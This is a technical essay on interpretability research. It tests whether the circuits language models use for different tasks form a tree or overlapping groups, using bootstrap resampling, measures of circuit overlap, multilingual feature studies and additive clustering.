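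Such simulations are a guide, not an established test. Gray and colleagues tried several ways to judge the significance of delta scores and Q-residuals, including simulation from a fitted model, and found none that was powerful and robust enough. The error rate is also unknown for most circuits. Estimating it requires finding the same circuits again from new examples, which would also show whether the tree's branches are stable.

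## Would the same tree come back from new data?

A task tree comes from a limited set of prompts, tasks and models, and a different set might give different branches. Researchers can check this by repeating the measurements or by simulating new measurements from the data they already have. Even a tree that comes back every time may be the wrong kind of structure for describing the computation that tasks share.

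### The bootstrap for trees

Bradley Efron's bootstrap, from 1979, imitates new data by drawing from the old data with replacement. Joseph Felsenstein applied it to evolutionary trees in 1985. In that setting, as Chakerian and Holmes describe it, the researcher resamples the positions in a set of aligned DNA sequences. For a component-by-task table, the equivalent steps are:

1. Draw as many components as the table has, putting each one back before the next draw. Some will appear several times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
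2. Recalculate the distances between tasks and build a tree with the same linkage.
3. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times.
4. For each group of tasks in the original tree, count the share of new trees that contain exactly that group.

This share is the group's bootstrap support. A support of 90% does not mean that the group has a 90% chance of being real.

A correct branch can have low support if it depends on very few components. Suppose a network has 16 components, of which 15 serve tasks A, B and C and one serves only A and B. The sharing forms a perfect tree, but a resample leaves out that one component with probability (15/16)¹⁶, or 0.36, and the three tasks then look identical. The support for grouping A with B is therefore only 64%. If three of the 16 components served only A and B, the support would be 96%.

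### High support in a crossed network

High support can also mislead. The crossed network, which adds or copies in digits or in words, has eight components for operations, six for formats and two in the backbone. Suppose we measure the distance between two tasks by counting the components that only one of them uses. Tasks with the same operation differ only in their format components, and tasks with the same format differ only in their operation components. So a resample gives a tree split by operation whenever it contains more operation components than format components.

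We can now enlarge the network without changing its proportions:

| Components | For operations | For formats | Support for grouping by operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 6 | 70% |
| 64 | 32 | 24 | 86% |
| 256 | 128 | 96 | 98% |
| 1,024 | 512 | 384 | over 99.99% |

(These figures count a tie as half.) All four networks have the same crossed structure and the same delta score, 0.69, calculated from their overlaps. Support rises because operations have a small lead over formats, and a larger sample makes that lead more certain. In the largest network, the group of two digit tasks has almost no support, although more than a third of the components serve a format.

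The grid with 256 components gets 98% bootstrap support for its groups, while the perfect tree with one decisive component gets 64%. Bootstrap support measures how reliably the clustering method gives the same answer. It cannot show that a tree was the right form. With the tens of thousands of edges in a real language model, even a slight lead could produce support near 100%.

### Corrected percentages

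Raw support can also be a biased measure of confidence in a group. If all possible data sets are points in a space, a boundary separates those whose tree contains the group from those whose tree does not. When this boundary curves, the share of resamples on one side can be too high or too low. Chakerian and Holmes mention a 1996 correction by Efron, Halloran and Holmes, which searches for the boundary along paths between different trees.

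Hidetoshi Shimodaira's approximately unbiased (AU) test, from 2002, instead estimates the curvature by drawing resamples of several sizes. If the table has n components and each resample has n′, let σ = √(n/n′). The test fits two numbers, v and c, to the support at each size:

support = 1 − Φ(v/σ + cσ)

The corrected percentage (AU) is 1 − Φ(v − c), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, v measures how far the data lie from the boundary, and c measures the boundary's curvature. The R package pvclust, by Ryota Suzuki and Shimodaira, prints it next to the ordinary support at each join in a dendrogram. If the AU value is above 95%, we can reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the group does not exist.

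In the crossed network, the boundary is where there are as many operation components as format components. It is straight, so c is 0 and the correction changes nothing. The AU value rises from 70% with 16 components to 98% with 256, which would count as significant. "Exists" here means that the group would appear in the tree drawn from unlimited data, and a clustering method would draw a tree even then.

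### Components that vary together

The bootstrap treats each component as a separate piece of evidence, but a network's edges are not independent. The EAP scores of all the edges that leave one attention head share a factor, the change in the head's output. If that output hardly changes between the clean and corrupted inputs, these edges will probably all score near zero and drop out of the circuit together.

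This can greatly inflate support. Suppose the crossed network's 16 components are attention heads, and the researcher records 16 edges for each head, which always enter or leave a circuit together. The table now has 256 rows but only 16 separate pieces of evidence. Resampling edges gives the operation groups 98% support, but the correct figure is 70%, which comes from resampling whole heads.

Researchers can therefore resample blocks, such as all the edges of a head or layer. Choosing the blocks takes judgement, since heads in different layers may also work together. The meaning of the resamples is also less clear than in biology. A DNA sequence can be seen as a sample of what evolution might have produced, whereas a component-by-task table may already include every edge in the model. Resampling components is best understood as testing whether a branch depends on many parts of the network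 or only a few.

Removing components one at a time tests this more directly. Chakerian and Holmes did so with data on the activity of 16 genes, rebuilding the tree without each gene in turn. They then mapped the 16 new trees and the original using a measure of the distance between trees. The new trees formed three clusters, which shows that some genes influence the tree in similar ways. The same method would show which heads or layers a task tree depends on.

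### What to resample

Components are only one possible choice, and each choice answers a different question:

| Resampled unit | Question |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Is each task's circuit well measured? |
| Components | Does the grouping depend on many parts of the network? |
| Tasks | Would a different selection of tasks give the same groups? |
| Models or training runs | Do other networks group the tasks in the same way? |

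A tree can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, if the prompts for one task all share an odd phrase, resampling components could give high support to a group that disappears when someone rewrites the prompts.

Computing time also affects the choice. Kisako and colleagues needed about 5 GPU-hours to find one circuit and about 20 GPU-hours per model to score every circuit on every task. Repeating both steps for one model with ten tasks would take about 70 GPU-hours per resample. Testing a tree based on overlap takes much less, because EAP-IG scores the edges separately for each example and then averages. A researcher who saves the scores for each example can resample the examples without running the model again. A tree based on cross-task faithfulness needs new model runs for each new set of circuits.

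### New prompts

The simplest check of a circuit is to divide the prompts into two random halves, find a circuit from each and measure their overlap. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this for language models that grade text. They kept the top 100 edges from each half and averaged the overlap over ten random divisions. For four of their five models, the results were:

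| Model | Grammar | Entailment | Similarity of sentences | Preference between answers | Sentiment of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

All of these are well above chance, which was below 0.07. But an overlap of 0.22 between two measurements of the same circuit is lower than many overlaps between different tasks. Feldhus and colleagues report overlaps of 0.24 to 0.49 between different judging tasks.

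More data can help a lot. In Gemma-3-12B, the overlap for sentiment was 0.22 with 145 pairs of prompts and 0.47 with 500. Feldhus and colleagues doubt that the low figures for Gemma-3-27B mean instability. They suggest that the model has several equivalent routes and that each half of the data picks out different ones, because the two halves mostly agreed on which heads and MLP blocks matter (0.65 for grammar). That is plausible, but a tree built from edges would be unstable either way.

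Unequal reliability can also distort the shape of a tree. A badly measured circuit tends to have low overlap with every other circuit, including those that share its real components. Its task then joins the dendrogram late and looks isolated, though the cause may be too few prompts.

Splitting the data in half does not test whether the circuits depend on the wording of the prompts, because both halves use the same template. Bootstrapping over prompts from a single template has the same limitation. When Feldhus and colleagues reworded the instructions for three of the tasks, the circuits changed about as much as they did between two halves of the data. Renaming the labels in the prompt as well, such as "Sentence" to "Input", lowered the overlap by another 10 to 25 percentage points. The lowest overlap with the original circuit was 0.18, for sentence similarity in Qwen2.5-7B with only the top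 50 edges.

### Several circuits for one task

A leaf of the tree might not correspond to a single mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compares circuits for 32 variants of four tasks. The variants change the wording, the number of items or the kind of names, but keep the task the same. The average overlap between the variants' circuits ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and the kind of change.

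Even two circuits from separate halves of the same variant had an overlap of only 0.58, so these figures are not as low as they look. Of the study's 21 averages, 5 are above 0.58 and another 9 are between 0.50 and 0.57, so changing the variant often lowers the overlap only a little more than resampling does. Circuits with low overlap can also behave alike. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three have an overlap of 0.36, yet each does the other's task as well as that task's own circuit.

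The study's tests of faithfulness are stronger evidence. In 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, each circuit worked on the other's prompts. Only one circuit did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. In indirect object identification, for example, changing "Mary" and "John" to "Person X" and "Person Y" caused failures in both directions in all three models. A drop in faithfulness counted as a failure only if it was larger than the differences between bootstrap resamples of the test prompts, typically about 6 percentage points. That threshold is probably too low, because the resampling keeps each circuit fixed and so doesn't measure how much the circuit would change if the researchers found it again from new prompts.

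The result also depends on the method used to find the circuit. The GPT-2 circuit that scored 0.07 on sentences with two people and −0.62 on sentences with three came from plain EAP. According to the study, circuits this weak are not evidence about mechanisms. The EAP-IG circuit for the same sentences scored 0.73 and 0.42, a much smaller but still clear drop.

A circuit can also combine two mechanisms and still have fairly high faithfulness. When the researchers mixed arithmetic prompts with prompts about which object is in which box, the resulting circuit in Llama-3.1-8B had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. Each task's own circuit was nearly useless on the other task, with faithfulness scores of −0.17 and 0.12. In the mixed circuit, 15% of the edges came only from the arithmetic circuit and 55% only from the box circuit.

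If a task in a tree were actually a mixture like this, it would share components with two families and could make nested sharing look crossed. The study proposes grouping the prompts by their edge scores before looking for circuits. This grouping separated the variants in all seven pairs that failed in both directions. For the other pairs, circuits from these groups did not consistently show a clearer pattern than circuits from random groups of prompts.

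### A different set of tasks

Researchers' decision to include a task can affect how the other tasks are grouped. For example, in a tree recalculated from Kisako and colleagues' published scores for Qwen3-8B, using their method, verb agreement and pronoun agreement join at a height of 1.02. Hypernyms then join arithmetic parsing at 1.11, because they would join the agreement pair only at 1.21.

If we leave out verb agreement, pronoun agreement loses its closest partner and joins hypernyms instead, at 1.04. The pair of hypernyms and arithmetic parsing disappears, even though the model and the remaining circuits haven't changed. That pair formed partly because pronoun agreement, a better match for hypernyms, was already joined to verb agreement.

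Resampling tasks with replacement would produce duplicates, which join at a height of zero and make the tree hard to interpret. It is simpler to leave out one or a few tasks at a time and check which groups remain among the others. If each task's profile includes its scores on the other tasks, scores on the omitted tasks must also be removed. With ten tasks, leaving out one at a time takes ten new trees and no new runs of the model. However, this only tests the influence of tasks already in the study. If all the linguistic tasks are about single words, leaving one out will not show how tasks with longer texts would change the tree.

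### Other models

Kisako and colleagues did compare trees across models. They cut each dendrogram into two to six groups and compared the groupings with the adjusted Rand index (ARI). For a given pair of models, let p be the number of pairs of tasks that are in the same group in the first model, q the number in the second, a the number in both, and N the number of all pairs. Then

ARI = (a − pq/N) / ((p + q)/2 − pq/N)

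The term pq/N is the value of a expected by chance, so an ARI of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groups. Suppose one model divides ten tasks into two groups of five, and another moves one task across, making groups of six and four. Then p = 20, q = 21, a = 16 and N = 45, which gives an ARI of 0.60. Kisako and colleagues report the same median for two groups, so a typical disagreement at that level may be as small as one task placed differently.

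| Number of groups | Average ARI | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Agreement varies a lot between pairs of models, which the averages don't show. With five groups, the median equals the minimum of 0.37, so six of the ten pairs agree only modestly, at 0.37. The other four average about 0.92, which is almost perfect agreement.

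Comparing whole dendrograms avoids having to choose where to cut them. The trees for Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-2B are nearly identical, with cophenetic correlations of at least 0.95, while the tree for Llama-3.1-8B has correlations below 0.6 with all the others. Qwen3-1.7B is in between, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.76 with every model except Llama-3.1-8B. Neither size nor family explains this pattern, since Gemma-2-2B matches Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B better than Qwen3-1.7B does.

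The ten comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because they involve only five models and Llama-3.1-8B appears in four of the comparisons. All five models also received tasks from the same templates, so a quirk of the templates could produce similar trees in every model. And if all five had the structure of the crossed network, with operations slightly stronger than formats, their trees would agree perfectly but all omit the formats.

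The disagreements are also hard to explain, because the models differ in size, design and training data, sometimes in all three. Comparing the trees from several copies of one model, trained on the same data from different random starting points, would show how much the tree varies by chance.

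## Which components do tasks share, and do they cut across families of tasks?

Even a stable tree can leave out part of the sharing, so we also need to look at the shared components themselves. The shared backbone fits any tree, and so do components that only one family of tasks uses. Only components used by part of one family and part of another count against a tree.

### The shared backbone

The backbone is small in the edge circuits that Hanna and colleagues found. The median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10 without it, so in two circuits of equal size it makes up about a tenth of the edges they share. (Because both medians are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from almost nothing to a fifth.)

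The backbone is larger when the circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLP blocks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani studied six tasks in five models with two to four billion parameters. The tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, indirect object identification, recalling the colour of an object in a passage, and answering easy and hard science questions from the ARC benchmark. The colour task and both sets of science questions are multiple choice. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers kept the top 10% of components. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of its prompts.

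In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits share 17 components: 14 of the model's 28 MLP blocks and 3 of its 672 heads. Random circuits with the same numbers of blocks and heads would share only three or four blocks and would almost never share a head.

Li and Subramani checked what the three heads attend to just before the model answers. One head gives 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which is the same in every prompt. Another gives 74% to the body of the prompt, much of it to the parts that matter for the task: 34% to the digits in addition, 47% to the truth values in logic and 47% to the names in indirect object identification. The third splits its attention between the start marker and the body, and in the multiple-choice tasks it attends to the answer labels more than about 90% of heads do. The three heads look general-purpose, but Li and Subramani did not analyse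 the 14 MLP blocks.

Leaving out this backbone nearly halves the overlap between circuits. Based on the study's average counts, two of the six circuits share about 30 of the 87 components that belong to either, an overlap of 0.35. Without the backbone's 17 components, they share about 13 of 70, or 0.19.

Overlaps are even higher in the two Gemma models, but mostly because the models have so few MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26, and a typical circuit contains about 22 of them and hardly any heads. Any two sets of 22 blocks out of 26 share at least 18, so their overlap is at least 0.69 whatever the tasks are. The overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00 in these models are therefore very weak evidence that the tasks have anything in common.

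### Sharing within a family

Li and Subramani review early evidence, from comparisons of similar tasks, that tasks within a family share components. In 2024, Merullo and colleagues found that the circuits for indirect object identification and coloured objects in GPT-2 Medium share 78% of their attention heads. The same year, Lan and colleagues found a sub-circuit shared by related tasks in which the model continues a sequence. In 2025, Mondorf and colleagues found overlapping circuits for similar operations that edit a string of symbols.

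Li and Subramani point out that these results have two possible explanations. Similar tasks may share an algorithm, or they may share components that every task needs. To tell the two apart, the researchers disabled each circuit by setting its outputs to zero and measured a specificity gap:

gap(A) = drop in accuracy on A without A's circuit − average drop on A without another task's circuit

A gap near zero means that a task's own circuit matters no more to it than the circuits of other tasks. The researchers used EAP-IG and a second method, relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the ordinary gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution from layer to layer. The average gaps, in percentage points, were:

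| Circuits made of | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Neurons in MLP blocks | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Replacing the outputs with averages instead of zeros gave similar results. But the near-zero gap for heads and blocks doesn't rule out components that belong to one task or family, because disabling any of these circuits also disables the backbone, which might cause most of the damage by itself.

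Li and Subramani avoided this problem with a finer test. For each pair of tasks, they disabled only the components that one task uses and the other does not. Disabling the components specific to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, disabling its specific components harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. So, at the level of heads and blocks, addition is the only one of the six tasks with clearly specialised components.

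The evidence for families is better at the level of neurons. The circuits for easy and hard science questions overlap by 0.35 to 0.56, compared with at most 0.19 for any other pair. This is a very narrow family, since both sets come from the same benchmark. There is also some evidence for broader families. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Han and colleagues in which tasks from the same domain, such as language or social reasoning, shared more neurons than tasks from different domains.

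The families found in a network may also differ from the ones a researcher expects. Li and Subramani group the colour task with indirect object identification because both require the model to find information in the prompt. But with RelP, the colour task's circuit of heads and blocks also overlaps by 0.46 to 0.86 with the circuits for science questions, which require outside knowledge but share the colour task's multiple-choice format.

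### Sharing across families

Even published averages can sometimes show that components cut across families of tasks. In a tree, tasks on opposite sides of the first split share only the backbone, so they share nothing once it is removed.

The faithfulness tree separates formal from functional tasks, but the edge circuits of Hanna and colleagues do not form an exact tree with that division as its first split. If they did, a formal circuit and a functional one would share only the backbone, and their overlap would be about 0.01 or 0.02. The measured median for these pairs was 0.11. A different tree might still fit the shared edges.

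We can rule out every exact tree for Llama-3.2-3B. To make the table below, we subtracted the 17 common components from the average counts that Li and Subramani report for circuits of heads and blocks. The last column adds up the components a task shares with each of the other five, so a component counts once for every other task that uses it.

| Task | Components outside the backbone | Total shared with the other five tasks |
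|---|---|---|
| Addition | 40 | 45 |
| Logic | 45 | 60 |
| Indirect object identification | 43 | 55 |
| Colours | 43 | 75 |
| Easy science questions | 39 | 85 |
| Hard science questions | 38 | 75 |

The first split could leave a task alone on one side, put two tasks against four, or put three against three:

- A task alone on its side would share nothing with the others, but every task shares something.
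- A task with one companion could share at most all of its own components, so its total could not exceed the first figure in its row. Every task's total does.
- With three tasks on each side, every task has two companions, so its total could be at most twice the first figure. For easy science questions the limit is 78 and the total is 85.

No first split works, so the sharing between these six circuits is not nested. The rounding in the published averages is too small to change this result. The result doesn't show how many components cross, or whether the crossings come only from using units as large as whole MLP blocks.

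Combined tasks are another likely source of crossings. According to Li and Subramani, Mondorf and colleagues found that circuits for simple string operations can be combined to represent more complex ones. Suppose a model reverses a string and then repeats it, using the components for both operations. The reversing components are used for reversing and the combined task, and the repeating components are used for repeating and the combined task. These two sets of tasks cross. Any network that builds complex skills by reusing the parts of simpler ones will have crossings of this kind.

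Arithmetic may be a third case, but the evidence is thin. *K-MSHC* (Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty, 2025) searched Gemma-9B 20 times for small sets of attention heads that are enough to judge grammar, check equations or check the answers to word problems. Among heads found in at least half of the searches, grammar and equations overlapped by about 20%. Among heads found in at least three quarters, equations overlapped by about 10% with word problems and 9% with grammar. If equations share some heads only with grammar and others only with word problems, the two groups of heads cross. But some of the heads may serve all three tasks, and the difference between 10% and 9% is too small to interpret.

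### Languages and content

Multilingual models provide the clearest crossed designs, because a prompt's language can vary independently of its content. For example, a model can give opposites or synonyms, and can do either in English or French. Adding or copying numbers written as digits or words is crossed in the same way.

Anthropic researchers studied prompts like these in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. The model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages, as Willison (2025) notes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. ht0324, in a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reports that the researchers could swap the operation (opposite or synonym), the word it applied to ("small" or "hot") or the language by intervening on the model's features. Switching to synonyms required about four times the normal activation, consistently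 across languages, as we would expect if the same features represent the operation in each language.

Giving opposites in French uses both a feature for opposites and a feature for French output. Of these two, giving opposites in English uses only the opposites feature, and giving synonyms in French uses only the French output feature.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, looked for this pattern across whole models. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They then trained cross-layer transcoders, which approximate the output of the MLP blocks with a set of learned features that researchers can trace from layer to layer. To measure how multilingual a feature is, they counted how many text sequences activated it in each language. If pₗ is the share of those sequences in language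 l, the score is

H = −( Σₗ pₗ log pₗ ) / log 5

A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. This held whether English made up 90% or 20% of the training text. A model trained without English showed the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6. The four-layer models did not show it.

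A feature that is active for every task in every language also scores 1, but it belongs to the backbone, so a high score doesn't by itself show a crossing. More direct evidence comes from tracing individual prompts, such as one that lists the seasons. Harrasse and colleagues found clusters of features in the middle layers that are active for equivalent prompts in several languages. They also found a small set of very active features in the final layers that identify the language. By intervening on these, they could suppress one language and substitute another. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* describes a similar division among small groups of neurons, in which one process maintains the target language and another represents meaning.

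This is good evidence that language and content cross, but it doesn't show what share of the features is involved. Some circuits, such as those for predicting determiners (words like "the"), were mostly specific to one language. A different transcoder might also divide the computation into different features.

The position of the shared layers is also a problem for a tree. In Kaarel's picture, a network makes a series of decisions, so two tasks share their early steps and then diverge. In these multilingual models, the same question in French and in Arabic starts out on largely separate paths, which merge in the middle layers and separate again near the output.

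Researchers can't see whether language and content cut across each other if all their prompts are in one language. In a study with only English prompts, a feature for English output serves every task, so it looks like part of the backbone. Hanna and colleagues and Kisako and colleagues both derived their task trees from English prompts, so those trees could not have shown this crossing.

### Tasks and prompt styles

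The same task can also be prompted in different styles. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, compared instructions ("The capital city of Japan is") with examples ("Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). They converted each attention head's output into words and looked for heads whose top ten words included one that described the task, such as "cities" or "opposite". They call these lexical task heads.

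In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for both prompt styles. Pasting these heads' average activations from either style into prompts with no instruction or example, such as "Japan:", raised accuracy by a similar amount, so the heads seem to serve the same function in both styles.

Other heads depend on the prompt's style. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Davidson and colleagues of function vectors, internal representations that make a model carry out a task. The heads that produce these vectors from instructions are mostly different from those that produce them from examples. If one of those heads serves several tasks but only when the prompt gives examples, it crosses any head that serves just one of those tasks in both styles. The published results make such a crossing likely, but proving it would require one table that lists both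 kinds of head for the same tasks and styles.

### How the unit and the method change the picture

The pattern of sharing in the same models can look much more like a tree when the circuits consist of neurons. In the study by Li and Subramani, neuron circuits barely overlap except between the two sets of science questions, which is close to a tree with one small branch and every other task on its own.

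The overlaps are small but larger than chance would produce. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuit for addition has about 916 neurons and shares an average of 51 with another task's circuit, compared with about 9 for random circuits of the same sizes. The published averages don't show whether the sets of shared neurons are nested or cross each other.

Neuron circuits also omit most of the neurons that matter for a single prompt. A task's circuit typically contains 3.9% of them, compared with 88.6% of the components that matter when circuits consist of heads and blocks. Two tasks could therefore use many of the same neurons on particular prompts without those neurons appearing in either task's circuit.

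Li and Subramani repeated their tests on Gemma-2-2B with features from sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into a large set of rarely active features. These circuits were about a tenth of the size of neuron circuits and about as specific to their tasks, but they also varied a lot between prompts. For indirect object identification, 256 features appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits, yet disabling all of them left accuracy at 100%. The researchers conclude that these features represent the sentence template, and that those that pick the right name differ from prompt to prompt. Comparing circuits like this one could group tasks by the wording of their prompts rather than by how the model solves them.

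The components in a circuit also depend on the method used to find it. EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and blocks for the same task and model overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. The Gemma models exaggerate this contrast, because their EAP-IG circuits are 93.5% and 98.5% MLP blocks and can hardly differ from one another. In the two Llama models, the overlap between methods ranges from 0.15 to 0.45, and in Llama-3.2-3B the overlap between tasks is about 0.35, so even there switching methods changes a circuit about as much as switching tasks.

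### One head, several roles

The same head can serve different purposes in two tasks. One of the lexical task heads that Yang and colleagues found produces words like "cities" when the task is to name a capital and words like "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. In another test, they pasted activations from prompts about a country's currency into prompts that should produce its capital. This did not improve accuracy as much as pasting in activations from capital prompts, although related tasks often share some lexical task heads.

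Mohapatra and Bassett tested how a head's role changes when the task changes but the information in the prompt does not. Each prompt states whether three connections exist in a small graph: A to B, B to C, and A to C. One instruction asks whether there is a path from A through B to C, and the other asks whether A connects directly to C. The researchers shifted the output of one head slightly in each direction and measured the response in a later part of the model:

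influence(i → j) = (zⱼ⁺ − zⱼ⁻) / 2δ

Here zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are the activations at j after a shift of +δ or −δ at i. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, one head's influence on a second was −0.0145 for the path question and 0.0010 for the direct connection. The first head's influence on a third more than doubled, from 0.0107 to 0.0238. The pattern of influence changed with the task in all five models tested.

The researchers then changed the task without changing the prompt. Each prompt for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B included a written instruction to read either fact 1 or fact 2. Adding or subtracting a vector in an early layer made both models answer as if they had received the other instruction, in all 512 prompts where the two instructions have different answers. The vector also changed which fact later heads responded to. When the written instruction was to read fact 1, it raised the share of two heads' response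 that depended on fact 2 by 79 and 97 percentage points in Gemma, and by 69 and 92 points in Qwen.

These heads may not carry out a different computation in each task. A head that passes on whichever fact the instruction specifies arguably performs one computation on different inputs. The head that produces "cities" or "companies" may likewise perform one computation, which is to output the kind of answer required.

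The effect of a head depends on the state of the rest of the network as well as on its own output. Mohapatra and Bassett fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen on graph tasks and asked them whether two connections both exist. They made the same change to one head's output in two situations. In one, the targeted connection could affect the answer. In the other, the second connection was missing, so the answer was "no" either way. When the targeted connection could affect the answer, the mean squared response in a later head was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen.

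These experiments use artificial prompts and a few selected heads, and the measured influence depends on the direction and size of the shift. The individual heads also had little effect on the answer. After the early edit switched the task, restoring either of the two heads to its original output undid at most 1.6% of the edit's effect.

If a head's role changes between tasks, that could justify splitting it into two components, which might remove a crossing and make the structure more like a tree. But splitting every component by task would turn any network into a perfect tree, so each split needs its own evidence. One useful test is to move activations between tasks, as Yang and colleagues did. If activations from one task work equally well in another, the component probably does the same job in both and should stay whole. By this standard, the lexical task heads should stay whole across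 prompt styles, but there is a case for splitting some of them between tasks. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the synonym feature worked at similar strengths in several languages, so splitting it by language to preserve the tree would be hard to justify.

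## How can an overlapping structure be fitted and compared with a tree?

Components that cut across families rule out an exact tree, but so do ordinary errors of measurement. A poor fit therefore means little until another structure fits better. The rival has to let a task belong to several groups at once, and there are four main ways to look for one:

| Method | Input | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
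| Counting crossings | Component-by-task table | Number of conflicting pairs | Low |
| Additive clustering | Similarities between tasks | Overlapping groups, each with a weight | No fast method is sure to find the best groups |
| Split networks | Distances between tasks | A drawing with boxes where groupings conflict | Low for a few hundred tasks |
| Bayesian comparison | Component-by-task table | A score for each kind of structure, or several groupings at once | A long search through possible structures |

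Psychologists studying judgments of similarity and biologists studying DNA developed most of these methods. Hanna and colleagues and Kisako and colleagues both built their task trees with hierarchical clustering, which doesn't produce an overlapping structure to compare with the tree.

### Counting the crossings

Two components conflict when their sets of tasks cross. In the invented network that adds or copies, in digits or in words, 48 of the 120 pairs of components conflict.

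The count takes little compute even for a large model. The edges of GPT-2 small form about 528 million pairs, but edges that serve the same set of tasks have the same conflicts. Ten tasks allow only 1,023 sets, so there are at most 522,753 pairs of sets to check.

The table is less reliable than the arithmetic, because its ones and zeros depend on a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is a score of 0.10 and two components in a nested network have these scores:

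| | Verb agreement | Pronoun agreement | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component b | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Component c | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

Component b serves all three tasks and c serves two of them, so they are nested. If a new set of prompts lowers b's score on pronoun agreement from 0.11 to 0.09, b seems to serve only verb agreement and capitals, and it crosses c. One remedy is to use two cut-offs, such as 0.07 and 0.13, leave cells with scores between them blank, and count only conflicts that don't depend on a blank cell. This removes the false conflict between b and c but will also miss some real ones.

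We can also estimate how many conflicts a tree would produce through errors in the table alone. The best tree for the crossed example splits the tasks by operation. To make the table fit this tree, we have to assume that each of the six format components serves only one task and that its other entry is a mistake. That makes 6 mistakes in 64 cells, or about 9%. If this tree were correct and each cell had a 9% chance of being wrong, there would be about 14 conflicts on average, less than a third of the 48 in the table. A simulation would also show how often such a tree produces 48 or more.

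Real circuits probably contain many more mistakes. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* found an overlap of 0.58 between circuits from two halves of the same data. If the two circuits are equal in size, each lacks about 27% of the other's edges. Errors on that scale would produce many conflicts even in a perfectly nested network. The six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B that no exact tree fits need the same comparison before anyone can attribute the misfit to the network.

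### Overlapping clusters

Roger Shepard and Phipps Arabie proposed additive clustering in 1979 as a model of how people judge similarity. The similarity of two items is the total weight of the groups that contain both:

s(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ + c

Here fᵢₖ is 1 if item i belongs to group k and 0 otherwise, wₖ is the group's nonnegative weight, and c is the same constant for all pairs. The groups can overlap in any way, so nested groups are a special case.

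In the crossed example, let the similarity of two tasks be the number of components they share. A constant of 2, a weight of 4 for each operation and a weight of 3 for each format reproduce every count:

| Pair of tasks | Calculation | Shared components |
|---|---|---|
| Same operation | 2 + 4 | 6 |
| Same format | 2 + 3 | 5 |
| Neither | 2 | 2 |

The constant is the number of components in the shared backbone, and each weight is the number of components that serve the group. Removing the format groups gives a nested model. Its best fit predicts 6 for pairs of tasks with the same operation and 3.5 for all other pairs, which explains only 48% of the variance in the counts.

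The exact fit is less impressive than it looks, because the model uses five numbers to match six counts. We could reproduce any table by giving every pair of tasks its own group. The best small set of groups is also hard to find. Ten tasks allow 1,013 groups of two or more, and practical programs search combinations of these groups without a guarantee of finding the best combination.

A larger crossed design gives a better test. Corter and Tversky (1986), in *Extended Similarity Trees*, drew nine faces that combined three head shapes with three expressions, and asked 39 people to rate the similarity of all 36 pairs. An additive tree grouped the faces by shape, so it could not show that, among faces with different shapes, two smiling ones are more alike than a smiling one and a frowning one. The tree explained 58% of the variance.

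Corter and Tversky's alternative, the extended tree, adds marked segments to a tree. A marked segment is a piece of branch that appears in several places and stands for a feature shared by the items there. Its length doesn't count towards the distance between two items that share it. With one marked segment for each expression, the extended tree explained 99% of the variance. It had 15 parameters, the same as the additive tree, because it needed three fewer ordinary branches.

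The program still chose its segments after seeing the ratings, so Corter and Tversky randomly split the participants into two halves, fitted the model to one half's ratings and compared it with the other half's. Over ten splits, the average correlation was 0.975. A tree that explains 58% of the variance has a correlation of only about 0.76, even with the data it was fitted to.

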